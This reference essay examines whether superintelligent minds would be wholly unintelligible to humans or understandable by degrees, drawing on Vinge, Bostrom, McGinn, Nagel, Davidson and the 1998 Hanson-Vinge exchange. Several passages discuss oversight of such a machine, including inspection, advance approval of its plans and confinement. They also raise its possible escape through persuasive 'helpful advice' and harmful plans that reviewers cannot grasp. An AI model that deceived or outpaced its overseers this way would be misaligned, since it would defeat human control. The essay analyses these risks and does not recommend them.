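# Would superintelligent machines be wholly unintelligible to humans, or understandable by degrees?

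## What it would mean for a machine mind to be unintelligible

A superintelligence is a mind, so far hypothetical, that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have argued for decades about whether people could understand such a mind. Some think we could understand it no better than a goldfish understands our conversation. Others expect our understanding to decline gradually, as an ordinary listener's does when trying to keep up with a specialist. Still others think humans can already understand anything that anyone can explain. They disagree partly about machines and partly about the word "understand", which covers several abilities that need not go together.

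### Faster minds and better minds

The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from creative work in science to dealing with people and judging wisely. He left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. He ruled out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A chess program doesn't qualify either, because it beats everyone only at chess.

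*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human, defines superintelligence more strictly, as capability beyond that of large groups of top human experts combined. The choice of definition matters for intelligibility because a team can often understand what no member understands alone. A large and patient institution might still understand a machine that outclasses every individual.

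A mind can exceed ours by being faster or by being better. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge separated the two in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium that March. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that within some years, by the prisoner's clock, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally opened the door. "Strong superhumanity" meant something more than extra speed, though Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be like. As an illustration, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog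 life, would arrive at any human insight. He allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* similarly distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and works best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't. Bostrom explained quality by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain cognitive capacity with people who lack it. Someone who starts from the second comparison will probably find total unintelligibility less natural than someone who starts from the first. A threshold at some level of intelligence also requires a scale, and the guide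 points out a difficulty in defining one for quality. We know what it means for a person to think ten times faster, but it is not obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of thought by ten.

Speed and quality would make a superior mind hard to understand in different ways. A mind that is only faster than a human one thinks thoughts of a human kind. If it kept a readable log, a person could follow any page, but the log would be too long to read. At a million times human speed, the mind would do about 38,000 years of thinking in two weeks. With a mind of higher quality, even a single page might be beyond any human reader, however long they spent on it. Claims of total unintelligibility are about quality, though quantity alone might overwhelm human overseers in practice.

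### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the idea in print. In the 1993 essay he argued that within thirty years technology would produce intelligence greater than ours, through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such minds would then drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds, on ever shorter time scales. He called this event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The word comes from physics. The Long Now Foundation explains it using the centre of a black hole, where, as Stephen Hawking put it, the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down.

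Vinge's "opaque wall" is a remark about novelists. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead. Vinge reported that they now felt a wall across the future, because their most diligent extrapolations soon ended in "the unknowable". He called the period beyond the wall the Post-Human era. He put the claim more strongly in interviews, telling Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", and telling the interviewer Blaschke that the later world is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity".

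In his 1993 essay, Vinge used comparisons with animals mostly to make points about pace and control, though people usually remember them as the argument itself. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments faster still would be ahead of us by a similar margin. On control, he argued that a superhuman machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He turned to comprehension with the example of a dog's mind run at high speed, and again at the very end, where he approvingly quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson on mind that has passed "beyond the scale of our comprehension". The goldfish comparison came later, in a 2008 conversation reported in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after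 Vinge's death. Vinge observed that a goldfish could not understand the interview he was giving that afternoon. He also said he was closer than most people to the view that nobody can see past the event horizon (the boundary of a black hole, from which no light escapes).

Vinge was candid about how little support he had for the claim. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the Singularity. He still expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at bandwidths far above speech or writing, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem, and he thought that some notions of ethics would still apply among them. If those guesses are worth anything, humans can understand some things about such minds.

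Vinge's wall is also a limit on foreseeing the future, and a future can be unforeseeable without containing any unintelligible minds. Nobody in 1800 could have described the world of 1950, even though human beings made it. So novelists' failure to extrapolate is weak evidence about whether someone who could question the machine directly would understand it. Vinge partly conceded this to Orban, saying that his claims of unintelligibility might be moot if people became smarter along the way. He recalled that in 1982 the roboticist Hans Moravec had agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because Moravec intended to "ride that curve" and expected to find it quite clear what was going on. Much then depends on speed. In notes he added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003, Vinge (2013) contrasted a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman control arrives within a few hundred hours, with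 a "soft takeoff" over decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought a soft takeoff would be much easier to plan for, and it would also leave people time to learn.

### Five kinds of understanding

"Could we understand it?" combines at least five questions. The division is this reference's own, and a game of chess illustrates it. A novice who knows little beyond the rules is watching a grandmaster play a decent club player. In the middle of the game, the grandmaster gives up a rook for a bishop, which is a loss by the usual piece values.

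1. Predicting the outcome. The novice expects the grandmaster to win and would bet money on it, with no idea how the win will come about.
2. Predicting actions. She could not have named the rook move before it happened, and she cannot name the next one.
3. Recognising a good plan when shown it. She has now seen the move. She may sense that it is strong, or she may count the pieces and conclude that the grandmaster has blundered.
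4. Following the reasoning when someone explains it. A commentator points out that the bishop was guarding the squares around its king, and that an attack now breaks through in six moves. The novice can play the six moves out on a spare board and check the alternatives. If the commentator says only that White's position is "more comfortable", she has to take it on trust, and she has followed nothing.
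5. Producing the reasoning oneself. Left alone with the position for an afternoon, she would not have found the move.

A person can reach a later item on this list without having reached all the earlier ones. A chess player who has memorised old games may name the next ten moves of a familiar opening without knowing the reason for any of them. A spectator may follow a commentary perfectly and still misjudge the next sacrifice, because following one explanation does not teach her to recognise a good plan.

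The abilities also depend on different things outside the observer's head. To predict the outcome, the novice has to know what the grandmaster wants. The rules of chess mostly settle that, but the novice will lose her bet if the grandmaster has decided to let a child win. Vingean uncertainty, the term in writing on AI for being confident about the result without knowing the moves, also presupposes that the observer knows the goal. Following an explanation depends on an explainer who is willing, honest and good at explaining. A machine might be unintelligible in this respect because nobody has found a way to make it explain itself, rather than because the human mind is too limited to follow.

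### Three positions

The threshold view is that above some level of intelligence, a mind becomes wholly unintelligible to humans. On this view, a human trying to understand such a mind is like a goldfish watching a chess grandmaster, which no commentary would help. Comparing the human to a chess novice would be misleading, because the novice and the grandmaster have the same kind of brain and differ mainly in training. Vinge's remarks about the unknowable are the best-known statement of this view. A related idea in philosophy is cognitive closure, the idea that a mind may be unable to grasp certain properties or theories because of how it forms concepts.

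The degrees view is that understanding of a more capable mind declines gradually and in parts, with no point of total collapse. People might soon become unable to predict the machine's next step, but remain able for much longer to foresee its success or to see the merit of a finished plan. How long each ability lasts could differ by subject and from person to person. Critics put versions of this view to Vinge in a 1998 exchange.

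According to the universality view, the only threshold of understanding lies below humans, so humans can grasp any explanation given enough time and tools. Its defenders agree with Vinge that a real divide separates goldfish from humans, but deny that there is a second divide above us. They can grant that a superintelligence would think of things first, and that people might need years, notebooks and computers to catch up. They can also accept that people would be hopeless at predicting its reasoning, since they claim only that people could follow it.

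### "Wholly" and "not fully"

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two claims. A mind is *not fully intelligible* if at least one kind of understanding fails for at least some of what it does, and *wholly unintelligible* if every kind fails for everything it does. Almost nobody denies that a superintelligence would fit the first description, as do a grandmaster, one's spouse, and any large computer program that no single engineer has read in full. The second claim is much stronger, and showing that we would miss something does nothing to establish it.

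Vinge moved within a few sentences from the observation that no goldfish understands an interview to the broader claim that things smarter than us are beyond our understanding. But a goldfish can learn that a person at the side of the tank at a certain hour means food. It can then predict, in a small way, what a far more intelligent creature will do, without grasping the person's reasons. So the comparison supports the view that some kinds of understanding could disappear while another survives in a crude form, which is a grim prospect but falls short of total unintelligibility.

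Whether a mind is unintelligible also depends on who is trying to understand it and what help they have. A mind that an unaided person could not understand in an hour might be intelligible to a research community with a century, good instruments and other machines to assist it. Vinge uses a third standard when he writes of people "on our side of the singularity", who have not yet encountered the machine.

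### What depends on the answer

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition assumes that we could understand what the machine told us, as well as that it would be docile. If the threshold view is right about such a machine, people could obey or ignore its explanation but could not check it.

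Two other safeguards, inspection and advance judgement, rest on similar assumptions. In inspection, people examine the machine's workings to find out what it is doing and why. In advance judgement, they decide whether to let a proposed plan go ahead. According to Vinge, the engineer Eric Drexler hoped to confine superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely, which requires examiners who can tell a good result from a harmful one. On the threshold view, neither safeguard would be of any use once a machine passed the critical level, and people would learn about a plan only from its consequences. On the degrees view, both are worth having, and the practical problem is to find out where they stop working. If the universality view is right, the limits are time and effort, though these may be severe when the machine acts in minutes and the examiners need years.

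Vinge's prisoner is a reason not to rely too much on the threshold. The prisoner's mind is no better than its masters' minds, only quicker, yet it escapes by giving them "helpful advice" that they accept. People can therefore fail to control a machine even if, given enough time, they could have understood its every thought.

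## Philosophical arguments that some thoughts are closed to human minds

Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to support his claim that greater minds would be unknowable. Some philosophers have argued, for reasons unrelated to machines, that built-in limits put some truths beyond human minds. If they are right, a machine could in principle think about things that no human ever could. The threshold view requires at least this possibility, along with a good deal more.

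### Minds with blind spots

The standard definition of cognitive closure comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of it. McGinn argued that minds, like bodies, are biological products and vary between species. Something closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and something closed to a monkey may be open to us. Electrons are real even though a monkey presumably cannot form the concept of one. McGinn saw no reason to assume that everything real must be open to humans.

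He illustrated closure with an imaginary creature whose mind follows David Hume's theory that every idea is a copy of something perceived. The creature could never form the concept of an atom, because it has never perceived one. It could notice that a gas in a sealed vessel presses harder when heated, and it might sense that this needs explaining. But the explanation involves molecules, so the creature could recognise the problem without ever being able to solve it.

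McGinn also distinguished relative from absolute closure. A problem is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it, and relatively closed if some kinds of mind can solve it and others can't. Elementary arithmetic is relatively closed, for example, because humans can do it and armadillos cannot. Relative closure is enough for a superintelligence to understand what we cannot.

McGinn credited two predecessors. The linguist Noam Chomsky had distinguished "problems", which human minds are in principle equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which systematically elude them. Chomsky thought that all human science depends on a "science-forming faculty" with a particular structure, and suggested that the structure that makes us good at some tasks may make us bad at others. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020),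 in *The end of science?*, summarise him as arguing that every finite cognitive system has an internal structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Fodor called this condition epistemic boundedness and dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as "just incoherent". His argument would also apply to a superintelligence, which would have blind spots of its own, and it doesn't show that humans would share all of them.

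Chomsky called the existence of human cognitive limits a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology. The existence of some limits is hard to deny, but showing that any particular subject lies beyond them is more difficult. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, complains that people often conclude, without justification, that biological constraints close some subjects to us. Evolutionary arguments don't settle the matter either. The psychologist Steven Pinker reasoned that there was no selection pressure for a brain that could comprehend everything. Other writers reply that a large brain's benefits would not have outweighed its drawbacks unless it made the world intelligible.

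### McGinn's case for closure about consciousness

McGinn knew that the comparison with animals showed only that closure is possible, so he tried to prove it for one problem, how the brain produces conscious experience. He assumed that some natural property of the brain, which he called P, explains this, because the alternative is a miracle. He then looked for a way people might arrive at the concept of P.

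One route to P is introspection, which acquaints us with our experiences but never reveals how they depend on the brain. The second is perception of the brain. The senses present things laid out in space, and McGinn invited readers to imagine any perceptible feature of the brain that would remove the mystery, predicting that they would fail. The third is inference, by which scientists have reached many things that nobody perceives. McGinn argued that we form theoretical concepts by extending what we observe, as when we get the concept of a molecule by imagining very small versions of ordinary objects, and that we introduce only the concepts the data require. Physical data about the brain can always be explained without consciousness, so they never require P. If all three routes fail, we are closed to P.

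On this account, consciousness may be rather simple. McGinn wrote that "it is not the size of the problem but its type" that keeps us from solving it. He added that our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still make no progress, so long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. A mind that could solve the problem might have to think about brains the way we think about numbers.

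The argument is weakest where it relies on what people can now imagine. Someone in 1600 asked to imagine a feature of matter that would explain life would probably have failed too. McGinn conceded that a long history of failure is only suggestive. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, who described his position as close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism", took the same bafflement as a sign that our present concepts are inadequate (Nagel 1998). Bafflement would feel the same whether a subject was permanently closed to us or awaited a new concept.

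### Nagel's nine-year-olds and Davidson's translators

Nagel had earlier defended the possibility of closure with a thought experiment in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out the thought experiment in detail. Nagel imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand some truths, including many in mathematics, however patiently we taught them. He then imagines beings who stand to us as we stand to those people. It seems that these beings might understand things that we never could.

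Nagel argued against the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive. Something counts as possibly conceivable if we could acquire the concept of it, as a person who has never seen snow could acquire the concept of snow. "We" means people whose mental faculties are not dramatically above or below Nagel's own. He regarded the thesis as a form of idealism because it makes reality depend on what our minds can conceive, and he thought it looked "crazily self-important". He named the philosopher Donald Davidson as someone who held it.

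Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the claim that different cultures or scientific traditions live in different conceptual worlds. He observed that people who make this claim tend to undercut it. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, said that Hopi could not be "calibrated" with English, then used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant. Davidson proposed translation as a test, so that two people have different conceptual schemes only if their languages fail to translate into each other. The failure is complete if no significant range of sentences can be translated, and partial if some can and some can't.

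Davidson argued that the idea of a complete failure of translation makes no sense. To count an activity as speech, we have to credit the speaker with many specific intentions and beliefs. For example, a person who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright has to present himself as believing it, and intend to do so. But it is hard to see how we could attribute such specific beliefs to someone whose words we cannot translate at all. If every attempt at translation failed, we would lose our reason for thinking the noises were language. Davidson granted that the argument was incomplete without a fuller account of how translation and belief are connected.

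Davidson also considered how small differences might add up to a total one. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. If she told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated her correctly.

Davidson's later argument is that a scheme wholly different from ours would have to be largely true but untranslatable, and he denied that we understand truth in a language apart from translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who stated the conditions under which a sentence is true by restating the sentence. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and whoever states that condition has translated the sentence. For cases where translation fails only in part, Davidson argued that we have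 to learn what a stranger means and what she believes at the same time, and that we can do this only by assuming she is right about most things by our standards. Without that assumption, we could not tell a strange belief from a strange use of words. Anyone who identifies a point of difference has therefore already found a great deal of agreement.

Nagel objected that this confuses what is true with what we can express. Our general concepts, such as existence and truth, cover more than our specific ones, so we can sensibly say that there are truths about which we could never say anything more. If one of his nine-year-olds argued that every truth could be put into their language, he would be wrong, and it is hard to see why we should be more confident about ours.

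Edward thinks Nagel explained why the objection is intuitive without answering Davidson's appeal to Tarski. He offers a different example that lets Davidson keep his claim about translation. A child who knows how to play chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players show her on the board that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. She can't follow, and tests show that she never will, except in simple positions. Yet the explanation uses only concepts she has, such as "king" and "move". In the same way, superior beings might state truths that translate word by word into English but that no human could understand.

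McGinn's Humean creature lacks a concept, whereas the child has all the concepts but can't hold the reasoning together. A notebook or more years to learn might help her, though Edward stipulates that nothing short of better mental faculties would. She still understands something about the game, because she knows that the player resigned because the position was lost.

Davidson's argument therefore has only a limited bearing on the threshold view, because it is about evidence. Its conclusion, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts or beliefs. This leaves open the possibility of a wholly unintelligible mind that nobody could identify as one. The argument also concerns speech, and a machine might show its ability in other ways, by winning games or producing engines that work, without anyone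 interpreting its internal records. Still, anyone who says the machine won is crediting it with a goal, so people who describe a machine as superintelligent have usually already begun to interpret it.

### Whether using a theory counts as understanding it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of using "understanding" in two senses. People understand part of the world when they represent it coherently and accurately, and they understand a theory when it makes intuitive sense to them. Either can occur without the other. A student may perfectly grasp Ptolemy's false, Earth-centred astronomy. They say McGinn overlooked the reverse case, in which people possess a true theory that nobody can grasp intuitively. He described heads spinning "in theoretical disarray" and concluded that the true theory was out of reach.

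The charge is fair to much of McGinn's book *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), the source of that phrase, and to the step in his 1989 paper where he invites readers to imagine a solution. It is less fair to the step about inference, where he claimed that we could never introduce the concept of P. That claim may be false, but it is about whether we could have the theory at all. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge in a footnote that they have refuted an argument for closure but have not shown that the mind is open to everything.

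Boudry and colleagues added a positive case in 2020, observing that arguments for closure usually concern one unaided brain, while almost no science works that way. Instruments turn ultraviolet light and gravitational waves, which people cannot sense, into something they can see. Scientists use mathematics and computers to model the climate, which nobody can do in their head. Physicists collectively understand every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle detected by a vast collaboration, though probably no single physicist does. Mathematicians can count the edges and faces of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, without being able to picture one.

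Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and might well have reported that a species adapted to medium-sized objects at low speeds would never understand curved space-time. The visitors would have been wrong, although human biology has changed little since. If human inquiry does have a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to resemble a swamp more than a wall, with each advance taking more effort than the last but no point at which progress becomes impossible.

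Boudry and colleagues want those who believe in closure to show that no possible combination of tools would bring us closer to an answer. That is hard to show, since nobody can list the tools of the future. But an open-ended supply of tools doesn't guarantee that we can understand everything, just as a person can write down odd numbers forever without reaching an even one. Boudry and colleagues accept that some theories may remain beyond everyone's understanding. The physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people can grasp any explanation.

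Their main example is quantum mechanics. The physicist Richard Feynman remarked, "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics." The theory assigns to each possible result of a measurement a number called an amplitude, which may be negative or complex, and the probability of the result is the square of the amplitude's size. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, with an amplitude of ½ for one and −½ for the other. With either route open alone, the particle arrives with probability ¼. With both open and nothing recording which route it takes, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring and get (½ − ½)² = 0, where everyday reasoning suggests ¼ + ¼ = ½. Opening the second route therefore stops the particle from arriving at all. The mathematics is easy, and experiments confirm this kind of cancellation, but it is hard to explain what is happening in a way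 that feels satisfying.

Whether physicists understand the theory anyway depends on what they can do with it. Someone with a sealed box that prints the right probabilities for any experiment could predict outcomes, but she would have no idea why the numbers come out as they do and could not tell if the box broke. She would not understand the theory even by Vlerick and Boudry's own standard, which requires a connected set of claims about the facts. A beginning student does better. According to Boudry and colleagues, she has to trust the mathematics and calculate carefully to get even trivial results, but she can follow and check each step. An expert often knows what sort of answer to expect before calculating, and senses when a conclusion is wrong. Experts develop these abilities partly by using metaphors, such as waves, and by switching between different mathematical formulations of the theory.

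The expert can predict results, recognise a good calculation, follow a derivation and produce a new one, but she lacks an everyday picture of what happens between measurements. It seems reasonable to call this incomplete understanding. The owner of the box has only the crudest kind of understanding. If a superintelligence gave us a theory, much would depend on whether we ended up like the expert or the owner of the box.

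People can work with quantum mechanics without an intuitive picture of it, but this does not mean they could work with every true theory. Humans devised quantum mechanics, so it was bound to be a theory that humans could work with, using pencil and paper and help from colleagues. A theory devised by a superior mind would not have to meet that condition.

### What must be added to reach total unintelligibility

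Even if McGinn is right that some subjects are closed to us, and a superintelligence understands one of them, we might still understand other things about the machine. McGinn gives the example of a man born blind, who he says cannot grasp the concept of a visual experience of red. The rest of a sighted friend's mind is still open to this man. He can predict that drivers will stop at a red light, follow a lecture on optics and argue about politics with his friend.

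To get from "it grasps something we cannot" to "we can grasp nothing of it", a defender of the threshold view has to add at least four claims:

1. The closed concepts enter into everything the machine thinks, including its thoughts about arithmetic, bridges and what people want.
2. No part of that thinking can be restated in concepts we have, even roughly.
3. No instrument, mathematics, division of labour or patient explanation by the machine would make up for the missing concepts.
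4. The failure extends to every kind of understanding, so that we could not even predict what the machine will achieve.

The first claim is not absurd. Number enters into so much of human life that a creature without the concept would miss something in most of what we do, and a superintelligence might have a concept that mattered as much to it. But closure as these philosophers describe it affects some subjects and not others. McGinn thought that people are good at explaining one another's actions by beliefs and desires but have no idea how brains produce consciousness. Davidson's point that we need a good deal of common ground to identify a difference at all counts against the second claim, and the history of science that Boudry and colleagues describe counts against the third.

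The fourth claim is the hardest to defend. People might see that bridges built to the machine's designs stay up, and rely on the next one, without understanding the ideas behind the designs, just as a goldfish can learn when to expect food.

Closure also fits poorly with the idea of a threshold at some level of intelligence. For McGinn, what a mind can grasp depends on how it forms concepts, and more general intelligence would not make a closed subject understandable. A machine that took all its concepts from human writing might outthink everyone and still share our blind spots, while a fairly unintelligent creature that formed concepts differently might not share them. Nagel's comparison does concern level of intelligence, so it comes closer to supporting the threshold view. But people with a mental age of nine understand a good deal about other adults. They can tell that someone is cooking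 supper, and why, and can follow part of an explanation of her tax return.

Even one subject closed to human minds could be dangerous. If the harmful part of a machine's plan depended on a concept that humans cannot form, reviewers might understand every other part and approve the plan.

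## Arguments that understanding fades by degrees

Philosophers who argue for closure usually have one subject in mind, such as consciousness, but Vinge's claim was about whole minds. The most detailed criticism of it came in 1998, mostly from people who also expected machines to overtake us. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson explains that talk about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and for two weeks that September anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would transform human nature.

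### Hanson's fog

In July, Hanson (1998) had written on the same list, in *Incomprehensible Minds*, that if a superintelligence were as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants, this would be "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". Psychology, neuroscience and AI research already have concepts for describing the minds of humans, animals and computers. Hanson thought people could use them to imagine a "zoo" of possible minds, then work out when someone could build each type and which types would win out in competition. Nobody could trace all the ways these minds might interact, so our ability to predict fades into a "fog of possibilities". Someone who believes in incomprehensible minds has to make the stronger claim that creatures people cannot imagine will appear long before people have built most of the zoo they can imagine, and that those creatures will be the ones that matter.

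In his formal comment, Hanson asked whether comprehension really follows a single ranking of intelligence, in which each creature understands nothing of any creature much more intelligent than itself. He thought that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension. Although Hanson didn't mention it, a goldfish doesn't understand a snail or another goldfish either, so the distance between its intelligence and ours can hardly be what stops it from understanding us.

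According to Hanson, one mind's grasp of another's general nature depends on whether it can think abstractly at all, and on how much it knows about minds. Humans can think abstractly and have made a good start on learning about minds. He added that even some "really stupid" computer programs could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail. CYC, a project to give a computer common-sense knowledge, needed less detail than most.

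That example is weaker than the rest of his case. A program can store a statement and draw consequences from it without understanding it as a person would, and an explanation "in enough detail" might run to a million pages. Hanson granted that individuals may have a limit on the complexity they can handle, but he denied that humanity as a whole has one, since groups already manage systems that no member fully understands. He also allowed that the best understanding of the most competitive new minds might require concepts nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't learn them.

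Hanson thus comes close to the universality view about what people could eventually understand. His image of fog is about what they can foresee, and on that question he holds a version of the degrees view.

### Butterflies and horizons

Other people on the list preferred to compare us with insects. The programmer Hal Finney objected that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand humans is no evidence about what happens to understanding across a large gap in intelligence (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998). To repair the comparison, he turned to insects' instincts. A butterfly's instincts amount to a rough model of its surroundings, good enough for finding flowers and avoiding predators. Finney asked whether that model works as well on humans as it does on everything else the butterfly deals with.

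Finney used insects' responses to people as an example. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is sensible because some of the people who come near them want to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived in our company. These insects predict very little of what people do, but they cope with the parts that concern them. Finney concluded that people might likewise reach some simple, correct conclusions about how superior minds will behave, even if they could not imagine the mental life behind the behaviour.

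The comparison offers limited comfort, because the butterfly's instinct works only against dangers like those its ancestors faced. Natural selection shaped it over many generations in which the slower butterflies died, and it offers no protection from insecticide. A crude model of a superior mind would also work only while that mind kept doing the same sorts of things, and inventive minds tend to do new things.

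Another commentator, Alexander Chislenko, wanted to replace "singularity" with "Concept Horizon". A horizon exists only for an observer, and it moves when the observer does. Chislenko thought most people had already reached the point of unpredictability. They had never tried to understand what drives modern civilisation, so a future full of smarter machines would confuse them about as much as the present did. Meanwhile, research organisations might build increasingly accurate models of the whole system. Michael Lorrey similarly argued on the email list that people's ability to imagine the future would grow with their intelligence, so they would never reach the Singularity.

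Chislenko's point about observers is sound, but much of the variation he describes comes from differences in knowledge. Someone who has never seen a computer can learn to use one in a few weeks, which no goldfish could do. Vinge's claim was about people who stay as they are, and Lorrey's receding horizon offers them little because it depends on people becoming more intelligent.

### What could still be predicted

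Bostrom, one of the thirteen, separated three things that people called "the singularity": very fast technological progress, the creation of superhuman AI, and a point beyond which we can predict nothing except perhaps what follows directly from physics. He accepted that the first two might happen but doubted the third. He called total unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that nothing can be known about the later world. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because they could not predict the effects of anything they did.

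Anyone who favours one way of building a superintelligence over another has already rejected the claim that the future is unpredictable, because accepting it would leave no grounds for the preference. The claim could still be true, since the future might be unpredictable whether or not we would like to steer it.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought people should be able to predict some of their behavior with economic reasoning. He also thought people might predict a good deal from a superintelligence's values. He argued that humans should be able to influence the first superintelligence's values because they will create it, and that a very powerful agent will make the world match its values. The future would then follow one of a fairly small number of "tracks", each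 ending in whatever arrangement of matter best satisfies a particular value. Bostrom thought a machine whose only goal is to turn the universe into park benches was perfectly possible, though he couldn't see why anyone would build it. Such predictions depend on how well the builders control what their machine ends up valuing. Bostrom acknowledged that a superintelligence might acquire unintended values, but he treated this as the result of a serious mistake.

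Bostrom also conceded that posthumans, the beings who come after humans, could in one sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Even if we knew that a superintelligence would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, we might be unable to compute what the universe would then look like, and we might have no idea what such intense pleasure would feel like. Yet he thought ordinary humans could still usefully predict many aspects of posthumans' behaviour, and even of their thinking. Similarly, a parent may have no idea what her teenage son enjoys about his music and still know that he'll be at the concert on Friday.

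The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that a prediction need not be certain. Nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the American presidential election of 1996, but anyone following the campaign could tell that he very likely would. Something is completely unpredictable only if we have no reason to think any outcome more likely than another. Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to say this of a world run by machines, since we can at least rule some things out. In 1982, for example, physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics that had been available since the 1920s to show that the theory forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. If quantum mechanics is right, no superintelligence will build one. People can therefore know some of the limits on a mind without knowing how it thinks. Nielsen was less confident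 about forecasting social and political institutions, which people find hard to do even for their own society.

Several participants also complained that the word "unknowable" discouraged analysis. Anders Sandberg said that many discussions ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything after the Singularity, just as religious believers end theirs with "It is the Will of God". Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others not to bother with analysis.

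### Vinge's replies

Vinge conceded a good deal when he reduced his position to two statements: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible. It compares new progress with earlier progress, so people who think understanding fades by degrees can accept it without changing their view.

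He noticed that the commentators objected most to unknowability, whereas most doubters in earlier conversations had questioned whether anyone could build a human-level mind. He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's suggestion that a creature with human cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, perhaps slowly. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed" picture increasingly plausible.

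In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one. A vast number of unconscious processes would gather and compare information, then pass their results to it. The creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Humans are already a little like this, since we are aware of very little of what our brains do. It is hard to say how intelligible such a mind would be. We might get on with it easily and follow the reasons it gave us, but those reasons could leave out most of what led to its decisions, and the creature itself might not know the rest.

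Vinge also mentioned a much stranger possibility, that people might fail to recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence at all and take it for a force of nature. Davidson's argument does not rule this out. In the same reply, however, Vinge recalled making a forecast about the world after the Singularity, even though he had called that world unknowable. He had suggested that any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. He accepted that Nielsen's examples showed there would be exceptions.

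Hanson then wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and that it was hard to object much to the softer phrase. He thought the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would accept that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of technological progress, but Vinge expected the same within a few decades. On 16 September, after Vinge had repeated his two statements, Hanson gave up, complaining that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

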